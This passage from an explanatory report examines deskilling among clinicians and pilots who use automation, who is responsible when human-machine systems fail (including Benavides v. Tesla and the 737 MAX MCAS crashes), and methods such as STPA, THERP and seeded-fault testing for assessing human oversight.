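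| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex. If the AI caused the fall, the effect is serious, because a missed adenoma can become a cancer.

The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall, because no comparable group of doctors went through the same six months without AI. Anything else that changed at the same time could explain it. Examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI to 1,382 afterwards, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed.

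The third row of the table gives some reason to suspect another cause. Doctors using AI found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than doctors at the same centres had found without it a few months earlier. The software should have helped, so either the doctors had lost more skill than it could make up for, or something else had made adenomas rarer or harder to find. Even if the AI was responsible, three months seems a short time for doctors who had done thousands of examinations to forget how to recognise a polyp. They may instead have grown used to waiting for the software's marks and searched less actively on days without them. Such a habit might be quicker to reverse than a lost skill.

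A trial could separate these explanations by randomly assigning centres to start using AI at different times and measuring doctors' unaided detection throughout. Until someone runs one, the Polish result is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided work, but not proof that AI harms it.

### What pilots forget

Aviation researchers have studied the problem for much longer, and their evidence suggests that some skills fade more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next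 and recognising a failed instrument.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found more decay in manual control. They asked 126 airline pilots to fly a precise landing approach in a simulator without the usual automation. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, deviated more from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. The airline hadn't assigned pilots to long or short routes at random, so other differences between the groups could have contributed, but practice is the most obvious explanation.

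The two studies use different standards. A pilot can keep an aircraft safely under control while flying a less precise approach than a colleague who practises every day. In a sudden failure, the loss Casner and colleagues found is probably more worrying, because the crew of Air France 447 could move the controls but didn't work out what the aircraft was doing.

### Keeping skills in use

Practising without automation is the most direct remedy, and Haslbeck and Hoermann's results support it for manual flying. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable. But a pilot who switches off the autopilot on a clear day and follows the map display gets little practice in navigation or diagnosis. If those are the skills that fade, pilots need to practise without the displays they rely on for these tasks, which airlines can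 arrange more safely in a simulator.

Simulators also let crews practise failures that nobody would cause on a real flight, but the exercises are predictable, so a pilot can pass the same check every year by remembering it. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave airline pilots emergencies such as stalls, first in the form familiar from training and then unexpectedly. The pilots handled the familiar versions consistently, but their responses to the unexpected ones were slower and more varied. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues reported in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018) that pilots who had trained with varied, unpredictable problems coped better with a later surprise. The groups were small, but the finding supports making existing training less predictable, which would cost little.

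Drivers rarely get any such training. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take over one second faster the second time than the first, which suggests that even one rehearsal might help. But part of that gain may come from expecting another request, and someone who rehearses at the dealership may not get a real one for a year. Owners of Level 3 cars still drive by hand on ordinary roads, so they are less likely than pilots to lose the basic skill. But a person who learned to drive mainly with automation might never acquire it.

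In medicine, the usual proposal is for doctors to work periodically without AI. At the detection rates in the Polish centres after they introduced AI, a clinic that switched it off one day in five would find adenomas in about six fewer patients per 1,000. The benefit is uncertain, because doctors in that study did 47% of their later examinations without AI, far more than most clinics would accept, and their unaided detection still fell. Either regular unaided work wasn't enough to prevent a decline caused by AI, or AI didn't cause the decline and the study gives no reason to introduce periodic unaided work.

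Whatever the answer, unaided sessions also let a clinic measure how well each doctor works without the software. Detection rates need hundreds of examinations to be reliable, so the clinic could also test doctors on recorded videos of known polyps, which puts no patient at risk. If a doctor's results fall, the clinic can offer training before the software fails and she has to work alone.

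## Who is held responsible when the joint system fails

A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas without software may miss one when the software is down, and the patient may later develop cancer. If the patient asks who was responsible, she could mean any of four things.

| Question | Possible answer for the missed adenoma |
|---|---|
| Who or what caused the harm? | The doctor's incomplete search and the software outage both contributed |
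| Whose task was it? | The doctor's, because the hospital assigned her the examination |
| Who deserves blame? | The doctor, if she hurried, or her managers, if they knew her detection had fallen and did nothing |
| Who must pay or face punishment? | Often the hospital, because many legal systems make employers pay for their employees' negligence |

People often infer one kind of responsibility from another. For example, they may reason that a doctor touched the controls last, so the task was her job, so the failure was her fault, so she should pay. Each of these inferences can be wrong, and much of the argument about responsibility for automated systems comes from treating them as a single step.

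### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave nobody to hold responsible. He started from the principle that people should answer only for what they can control. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

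Matthias thought learning machines fit neither case. He imagined a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. The building's owner didn't choose that behaviour, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harms they cause.

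The usual reply is that the people who design, buy and deploy a machine can answer for those decisions, even if they can't predict everything it does. Nobody knows which tumour a mammogram program will miss next, but its maker can measure how many it misses, and a hospital can decide whether that number is acceptable. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap in responsibility appears depends on how people choose to assign it, not on how complex the technology is.

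One of Matthias's own examples, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, supports this reply. Its developers had made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. Matthias concluded that the programmer could not justly be held responsible for those false alarms if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. He may be right about blame, but a patient can still reasonably ask the people who chose that balance of errors, and those who chose to use the program, to justify their decisions.

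Matthias also said he would mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is. The law can make a company pay for harm it neither intended nor could have prevented, and insurance can cover such harm when a driver causes it.

A narrower gap in blame remains when everyone took reasonable care and someone still got hurt. This can happen with ordinary machines too. In Matthias's example, a NASA technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss.

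Fault can also be hard to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out who was responsible. A hospital may know how its doctors used a program but not how the developer trained it, while the developer may know only about the training. Each can blame the other, and an injured patient may be unable to prove anything against either, even if both were careless.

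### Moral crumple zones

Matthias worried that nobody would take the blame, but Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worried that the wrong person would. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built it.

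Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Backup water couldn't get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed.

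The operators shut off the emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water. No instrument showed them the level directly, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. Over a third of the uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures, but also described the underlying problems as systemic. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the public story left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had put up with clogged filters for weeks, and the regulators who had paid little attention to valve maintenance.

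Elish's concept describes something that happens. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The concept is less useful as a guide to who deserves blame. Elish chose a few famous accidents and relied heavily on media coverage of them, so her cases can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. An operator with limited control can also misuse the control she has, as the Uber operator did by watching television.

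### Experiments on blame

Experiments can test whether people tend to blame the nearest human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A main driver shared control of the car with a second driver who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine.

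When only the person or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that made it. When both made a mistake, they blamed the machine less than the person. People therefore don't blame the human automatically, which goes against a simple reading of Elish. But the machine seems to get less blame when a supervisor fails to catch its error, and these cases matter most when one person watches one machine. Awad and colleagues worried that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their systems.

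In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) described cars with warning systems that only advised the driver. Participants gave the system a share of the responsibility if it used AI but not if it was purely mechanical, although they regarded both as tools. A warning system can't apologise or pay damages, and any responsibility people assign to it may be taken away from the driver or the manufacturer. Ben Shneiderman feared that talk of machine "teammates" would have this effect.

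Doctors worry more specifically about how a jury will see their decision to follow or overrule the software. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) had 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist sued by a patient for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

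| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Overruling a correct AI made the radiologist look much worse. Agreeing with a mistaken AI gave little protection, since the small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made some of them more lenient.

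A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to recall every woman the software flags. In the MASAI trial, radiologists kept false alarms down by dismissing most of the AI's highest-risk flags. Hospitals keep radiologists for this independent judgement, and fear of lawsuits could remove some of it.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI system's advice on a drug dose. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than doctors who rejected it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, doctors who rejected the advice and gave the standard dose had no similar advantage.

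Real jurors may reach different conclusions from the participants in these studies, who read a short description and answered alone. Jurors hear weeks of evidence, listen to lawyers for both sides and have to agree with each other.

### Two conditions for human control

Designers could try to build systems in which someone always has enough control to answer for the result, instead of asking whom to blame afterwards. This idea, called meaningful human control, came from debates about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

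- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** people can always trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that others may hold them to account for it.

Under the tracking condition, operating the controls is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. An automatic brake that stops a car for a child serves the driver's wish not to kill anyone, even if the driver never saw the child. A radiologist who signs whatever the software produces takes part in every decision, but the results may follow the software's training data more closely than anything she cares about.

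A company also can't satisfy the tracing condition with the common trick of printing a name on a form, because the named person has to understand the system.

Both conditions are hard to apply. They don't set a threshold for how well a system must respond to people's reasons, and those reasons may conflict, as when a hospital wants fewer recalls and a radiologist wants to miss nothing. Tracing an outcome to "at least one" person is also a weak requirement. A company could meet it through an engineer who understands the system perfectly, even if the driver who goes to prison doesn't understand it.

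Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* applies the tracking condition to cars that people and software take turns driving, including those with Tesla's Autopilot. A driver's reasons range from immediate intentions, such as pressing a pedal, to lasting aims, such as getting home without hurting anybody. A car can act on one kind of reason while defeating the other, and a Florida court has had to decide who was responsible for a crash in which that happened.

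### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, along an unlit two-lane road. Autopilot was on, but because it is a Level 2 system, he still had to watch the road. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes what happened next, mostly from facts that both sides accepted.

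Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while Autopilot kept steering. A message on the dashboard warned that the car would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. About a minute later he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The road ended at a T-junction. The Tesla detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, giving only a visual alert. The car ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

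McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 miles per hour. He said he had known that watching for stop signs was his job, not the car's, but he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

Other facts supported holding Tesla responsible. Tesla stated in its manual that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In three months of ownership, McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and carry on with Autopilot. He had already had one strikeout on the trip that ended in the crash, and one more chime would have given him another. Tesla had recorded this history but did not significantly restrict his use of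 Autopilot.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. McGee had already settled with them and was not a defendant. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored drivers' attention properly and warned them better. On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

| Award | Total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the harm | About $129 million | $42.6 million (33%) |
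| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Tesla owes | | About $243 million |

The percentages applied only to the compensation. The jury imposed punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, on Tesla alone, so Tesla owes far more than a third of the money despite having a third of the responsibility. It also mattered that the victims were not the driver. As Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains, most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been drivers. In most states, a driver with 67% of the responsibility would have collected nothing.

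Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, that the company had warned him repeatedly, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. It added that manufacturers would abandon new safety features if juries punished them whenever a reckless driver overrode one. If the verdict stood, Tesla wanted the punitive damages removed or at least cut to about $128 million, three times its share of the compensatory damages.

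The argument about braking is strong. A car that doesn't respond to its accelerator can also be dangerous, and the plaintiffs' own experts accepted that McGee might have crashed without Autopilot. But the argument doesn't explain why the car gave no audible warning of what it had detected, since a chime would not have overridden the driver. Tesla could also have responded to the 23 strikeouts without new hardware, by locking McGee out of Autopilot for a day instead of letting him reset it at the roadside. Nobody can know whether he would still have reached for his phone if he had been steering, though it seems less likely.

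In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's challenge to a $243 million verdict over a fatal Autopilot crash. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that she had sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for deliberate violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

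Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026, as did several business groups. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that in 2019 ordinary buyers did not expect a car to restrict where Autopilot worked, watch the driver with a camera or brake for objects outside its lane. It adds that such braking could make cars stop for hazards that aren't there and cause crashes behind them. In August, the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending.

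The verdict is therefore not settled law, and similar verdicts may remain rare. Tesla has resolved many other cases before trial, including another over an Autopilot death in September 2026 (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). Settlements compensate families but give other drivers and manufacturers no ruling on what each party was required to do.

### Duties that laws set in advance

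A lawsuit assigns responsibility years after the harm. Three recent sets of rules try to assign it beforehand, and they put the main burden on different parties.

| Rules | Main duties fall on | What the person at the controls must do | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company behind the self-driving system | Take over when the car asks | The government aims for full effect in the second half of 2027 |
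| UN rules on automated driving, adopted on 24 June 2026 | The manufacturer | Depends on the system and on national law | Probably from early 2027, in countries that apply them |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's provider and the organisation using it | Oversee the system | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |

The British law comes closest to matching responsibility with control. It requires each car that the government authorises as self-driving to have a company that answers for how it drives. A person in the driving seat while the system is driving, called the "user in charge", cannot be prosecuted for the car speeding or running a red light, but must still deal with matters such as insurance.

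The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and the warning period runs out. The Act requires that period to be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and requires the car to cope safely if they don't. Whether this is fair will depend on how long the period is, since some drivers take far longer than average to respond and could lose their immunity for being slow.

When an insured car causes harm while driving itself, a 2018 British law requires the insurer to pay the victims and lets it then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. Victims therefore don't have to wait to find out who was at fault, and they can be compensated even if nobody is to blame.

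McGee would have had no immunity in Britain, because a person using a Level 2 system is still driving the car. But the Act addresses his confusion by making it an offence to market a driver aid in a way that could mislead people into thinking the car can drive itself.

The UN rules require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, submit a safety case, test the car, and, once its cars are on the road, monitor them and report serious problems. Duties like these could have obliged someone to act on a pattern such as McGee's strikeouts, but the rules don't cover Level 2 systems. They also leave the question of who pays after a crash to national law.

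The EU's AI Act divides the duties of human oversight between the provider of a high-risk AI system and its deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, such as a hospital, to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

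These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and the operation of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Articles 14 and 26 don't apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

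Neither article specifies how many errors an overseer has to catch. A hospital could train its radiologists, give them authority to overrule the software and document all of it, without checking whether they notice when the software is wrong. The articles list competence and authority but not time, unless time counts as "support".

### The case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do the oversight they require, citing much the same kind of evidence as the experiments in which doctors accepted wrong advice. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable because they assume people can do this oversight.

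Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a program that often misjudges who is committing fraud. If the agency had to defend the program on its accuracy, it might have to drop it. But if it requires an official to review each decision, it can say that the program only advises. The official then approves most of what she sees, and when a family wrongly loses its income, the agency blames her and the vendor blames the agency.

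Green wants to shift the burden of proof to agencies, not to let machines decide alone. An agency would have to show that an algorithm suits the decision at all, and give evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review this case before the agency used the system.

Green's criticism applies more to some safety-critical work than to others. As Green asks, researchers measured whether the MASAI radiologists corrected the software, and found that they did. There is no comparable record for the people who approve the actions of AI agents, so his objection would apply to a rule that relied on their approval.

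### The case for a named person

There is still a good case for having one particular person decide. A patient who received a false all-clear is owed an explanation from someone who could have acted differently, and she can't get that from a program or an insurance payment. When several people each believe another is checking, the check may not happen, so giving one person the job makes it harder to neglect. Someone who knows she will have to answer for a system also has a personal reason to refuse a bad one.

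This last point is the strongest, but it doesn't favour holding the last person in the chain responsible. A radiologist who reads 50 scans an hour can't do much about a program that overlooks a certain type of tumour. The medical director who decides whether to buy the program has months to ask for its error rates and can reject it. If the law made her formally responsible for that decision, she would have a strong reason to demand evidence that the software and the radiologists work well together.

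Even if the director were named as responsible, someone would still need to be able to stop the system while it is in use. That person's failures would be put in proper context, because the director would have to explain why she had expected the radiologist to catch the error. The director may also become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a decision she did not control, if the hospital's board has already signed the contract and wants only her signature.

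### A test before blaming someone

Before holding someone responsible for a failure, an investigator should ask whether that person had the information, time, skill and authority to prevent it while acting would still have changed the outcome. This check follows from Elish, Green and the two conditions for meaningful control. Information that appeared on a screen too late to help doesn't count, and neither does a right to overrule the machine if nobody had time to use it.

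| | McGee in Key Largo | Operators at Three Mile Island | Co-pilots of Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A clear view, if he had looked up | No direct reading of the water level | Contradictory instruments and warnings |
| Time | About 11 seconds | Hours | Less than four and a half minutes |
| Skill | Yes | Poor training for such a fault | No training in manual flying at high altitude |
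| Authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Authority is the easiest of the four to grant on paper, so an investigator should look at what happened when people used it. An employee who may reject an AI agent's work, but is reprimanded for delays each time she does, has less authority than her job description suggests. The investigator should also look for evidence of skill, such as recent results on cases with known errors.

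If a condition was missing, the next step is to find out who could have supplied it. At Three Mile Island, it was the people who designed the control room and trained the operators. For the co-pilots, it was partly those who decided what their training would cover. Sometimes no one could reasonably have foreseen the need, and then the victims should get compensation without anyone taking the blame.

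McGee lacked information at the critical moment only because he was looking at the floor, so that doesn't excuse him. But Tesla had the record of his strikeouts, three months to act on it, engineers who knew what Autopilot couldn't do, and the power to lock him out for longer. Tesla also meets all four conditions, so McGee's guilt doesn't clear the company.

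## How to assess the risk of people and machines together

After an accident, an investigator can ask whether the people involved had the information, time, skill and authority to prevent it. Whoever approves a new system has to ask the same question in advance, and it is easy to assume the answer, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. A high reading from a single sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

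On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor wrongly showed the wing at a very steep angle, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. It did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few.

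NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing had assessed this kind of failure. Boeing made four assumptions about pilots:

- They would readily recognise a movement they had not commanded and counter it with the normal controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength to do so.
- They would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column.
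- They would follow the procedure they had memorised in training.

Federal guidance allowed these assumptions about pilots, and Boeing made them for all its models. Boeing therefore rated the failure "major", two classes below "catastrophic". The class determines how rare a failure must be and how much the manufacturer must do to prevent it, so the assumptions lowered the standard the machine had to meet.

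Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots could see the nose drop and feel the column get heavier. But its engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the sensor fault also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and triggered alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, rather than the single one in the simulator.

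The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots. The agency was working from preliminary information and accepted that training and experience also affect how pilots respond.

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew faced the same fault, switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser, and flew on by hand to their destination. The response Boeing had assumed was therefore possible, but Boeing had no good evidence of how often crews would manage it amid the other alerts.

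The risk from a fault depends heavily on how often crews mishandle it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fault occurs once in 100,000 flights. If crews mishandle it one time in 1,000, it causes one crash in 100 million flights. If they mishandle it half the time, it causes one in 200,000. Engineers need evidence of how often people fail at a task before relying on them to do it, just as they would need to know how often a valve sticks.

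### Finding the unsafe actions

Many traditional safety analyses start from parts that break. MCAS responded to a false reading as its designers intended, without breaking. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead starts from control, treating both people and software as controllers that give commands and receive feedback.

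An STPA has four steps.

1. List the losses to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands and the feedback.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might act unsafely in those circumstances, for example because its feedback is wrong.

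In step 3, the analyst checks each command for four kinds of failure. The table shows how each kind applies to the two switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor on the 737 MAX.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example with the cutout switches |
|---|---|
| The crew does not take it | The pilots keep countering MCAS but never cut the power |
| The crew takes it in the wrong conditions | They cut the power while the stabiliser is still forcing the nose down, and must hold the column back by strength |
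| The timing or order is wrong | They work through the speed and altitude checklists first |
| It ends too soon | They restore the power, and MCAS pushes the nose down again |

Several of these things happened on the Ethiopian flight. The crew appear to have cut power to the electric trim while the aircraft was still badly out of trim. Flight data suggest that they later restored the power and briefly used the electric trim, and that MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

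At step 4, an analyst would have asked why a trained crew might not use the switches. One reason is that the other alerts suggested different problems. Another is that Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement of the stabiliser, but MCAS moved it for about ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots had corrected it. Both are reasons to change the aircraft as well as the training. Boeing's later software compares two sensors and limits how often MCAS can act.

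Such a table is easy to fill in after two accidents. Before the accidents, an analyst would have had many other commands to consider and might have left the sensor out of the diagram. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can produce a long list of unsafe actions without showing which matter most.

### Estimating how often people err

Human reliability analysis is a way to estimate how likely people are to make errors. Its basic quantity is the human error probability, the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. If operators open the wrong valve 3 times in 1,000 attempts, the probability is 0.003.

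The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published in 1983 for the US nuclear regulator. The analyst divides a task into steps, looks up a basic error probability for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress and poor displays. The analyst then combines the adjusted probabilities to estimate how often the whole task will fail.

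THERP also adjusts for dependence between errors, such as when two operators misread the same gauge. The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that the second check fails if the first has failed. In the formulas, *N* is the basic error probability of the second check.

The table applies them to software that misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist who misses 20%, so *N* is 0.2.

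| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the radiologist misses a cancer the software missed | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *N* | 20% | 2% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 24% | 2.4% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 31% | 3.1% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 60% | 6% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

In each formula, the second check is certain to repeat the failure some of the time and works as well as usual the rest of the time. It is certain to repeat the failure 1 time in 20 under low dependence, 1 in 7 under moderate dependence and 1 in 2 under high dependence.

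Dependence between checks matters most when the second checker is very good. Even at low dependence, someone who normally errs once in 1,000 cases would err about once in 20 after the first check had failed. A designer who multiplies the two error rates as if the checks were independent could therefore underestimate the risk about fiftyfold.

Swain and Guttmann wrote THERP's formulas for people working in nuclear plants, so applying them to a radiologist and a program extends them beyond their original use. The result also depends heavily on the level of dependence the analyst chooses, which is largely a matter of judgement. Measured errors are a better guide where they exist. In the study of endoscopists and a real AI tool, the doctors' first answers were wrong 23% of the time overall but about 48% of the time when the tool was wrong. For the cases where the tool was wrong, THERP's formulas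 would give 34% at moderate dependence and 62% at high dependence. An analyst who had chosen "low" because the doctors answered before seeing the tool's result would have expected only 27%.

Regulators know that data on human error are limited. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the US aviation regulator and industry, which found no method for estimating the probability of human error with a particular aircraft design. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, lists dependence and errors of commission among the key gaps in the data for nuclear plants, and these are the two things an analyst most needs to know about a person who receives advice from a machine.

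The two methods work best together. STPA can show that a radiologist might accept a false all-clear, and human reliability analysis can give a first estimate of how often that would happen. If the judgment that the system is safe depends on this estimate, someone should measure the actual rate.

### Testing the whole system

Nuclear regulators call such a measurement integrated system validation. The US definition, given in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), is a performance-based test of whether the hardware, software and personnel together meet their requirements and support the plant's safe operation. Reviewers check who ran the test, which staff took part, what the testers measured and how they analysed the data.

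A test can go well and still predict little about real work. A paper published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes four kinds of validity that such predictions depend on. All four apply equally well outside nuclear plants.

- **System representation:** the test includes everything that would affect people in real use.
- **Performance representation:** the measurements capture what matters for safety.
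- **Test design:** nothing else, such as practice during the test, explains the result.
- **Statistical conclusion validity:** there are enough data to support the conclusion.

Boeing's simulator test failed on system representation, because it left out the alerts. No number of extra pilots would have corrected that.

#### Seeded faults

Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to plant errors in the work of AI agents would suit other machines too. Airports already use a similar method, in which software inserts an image of a fake weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener that the image was a test.

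A hospital that adds known cancer cases to its low-risk list should use cases that its software actually scored too low, because invented errors may be easier to spot. If it does this during live work, it also needs a reliable way to remove the added cases before anyone acts on them.

Choosing how often to seed errors is hard. If a real error occurs once in 2,000 scans, a radiologist reading 50 scans an hour sees one every 40 hours. A test with an error in one of every ten scans would keep her far more alert than her job does and overstate how many errors she catches at work. But at the realistic rate, collecting 100 seeded errors would take 200,000 scans, or 4,000 hours of reading. Even then, a measured catch rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

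A hospital can spread the test over many readers and several months of ordinary work. It can also test at two or three error rates and measure how steeply the catch rate falls as errors become rarer. If the fall is steep, the hospital should assume that the real catch rate is even lower.

#### Gradual failure

Seeded faults test whether people notice single errors. A separate test should make the machine worse gradually, because people may adapt to a slow decline without reporting it, as most participants did in the heart-sound experiment. This test should record how many cases pass before someone reports the problem or stops using the machine. Measuring only accuracy would not show this, since a doctor can correct many errors in a day without telling anyone that the system is failing.

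The tester should also include a fault that comes and goes, because intermittent faults are harder to diagnose than permanent ones. MCAS had looked like an intermittent fault to the pilots.

#### The right people and workload

The people in a test should resemble those who will do the job, have the same training, and face the same interruptions and time pressure. This realism makes the experiment harder to control. Watkins and colleagues explain that real reactor operators can reach a successful outcome in many ways, which makes their results hard to compare. In the NRC's simulator programme, a member of the research team therefore played the senior operator, so that each participant had a similar experience.

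Participants in the two studies acted as reactor operators in crews of three. They followed emergency procedures with two kinds of automation, one that waited for the operator's consent and one that acted unless the operator objected. The second kind sped up some responses but did not consistently lower workload, and in some scenarios it made participants feel more rushed, particularly on simpler tasks. Heart and brain measurements sometimes showed effects that participants' ratings did not.

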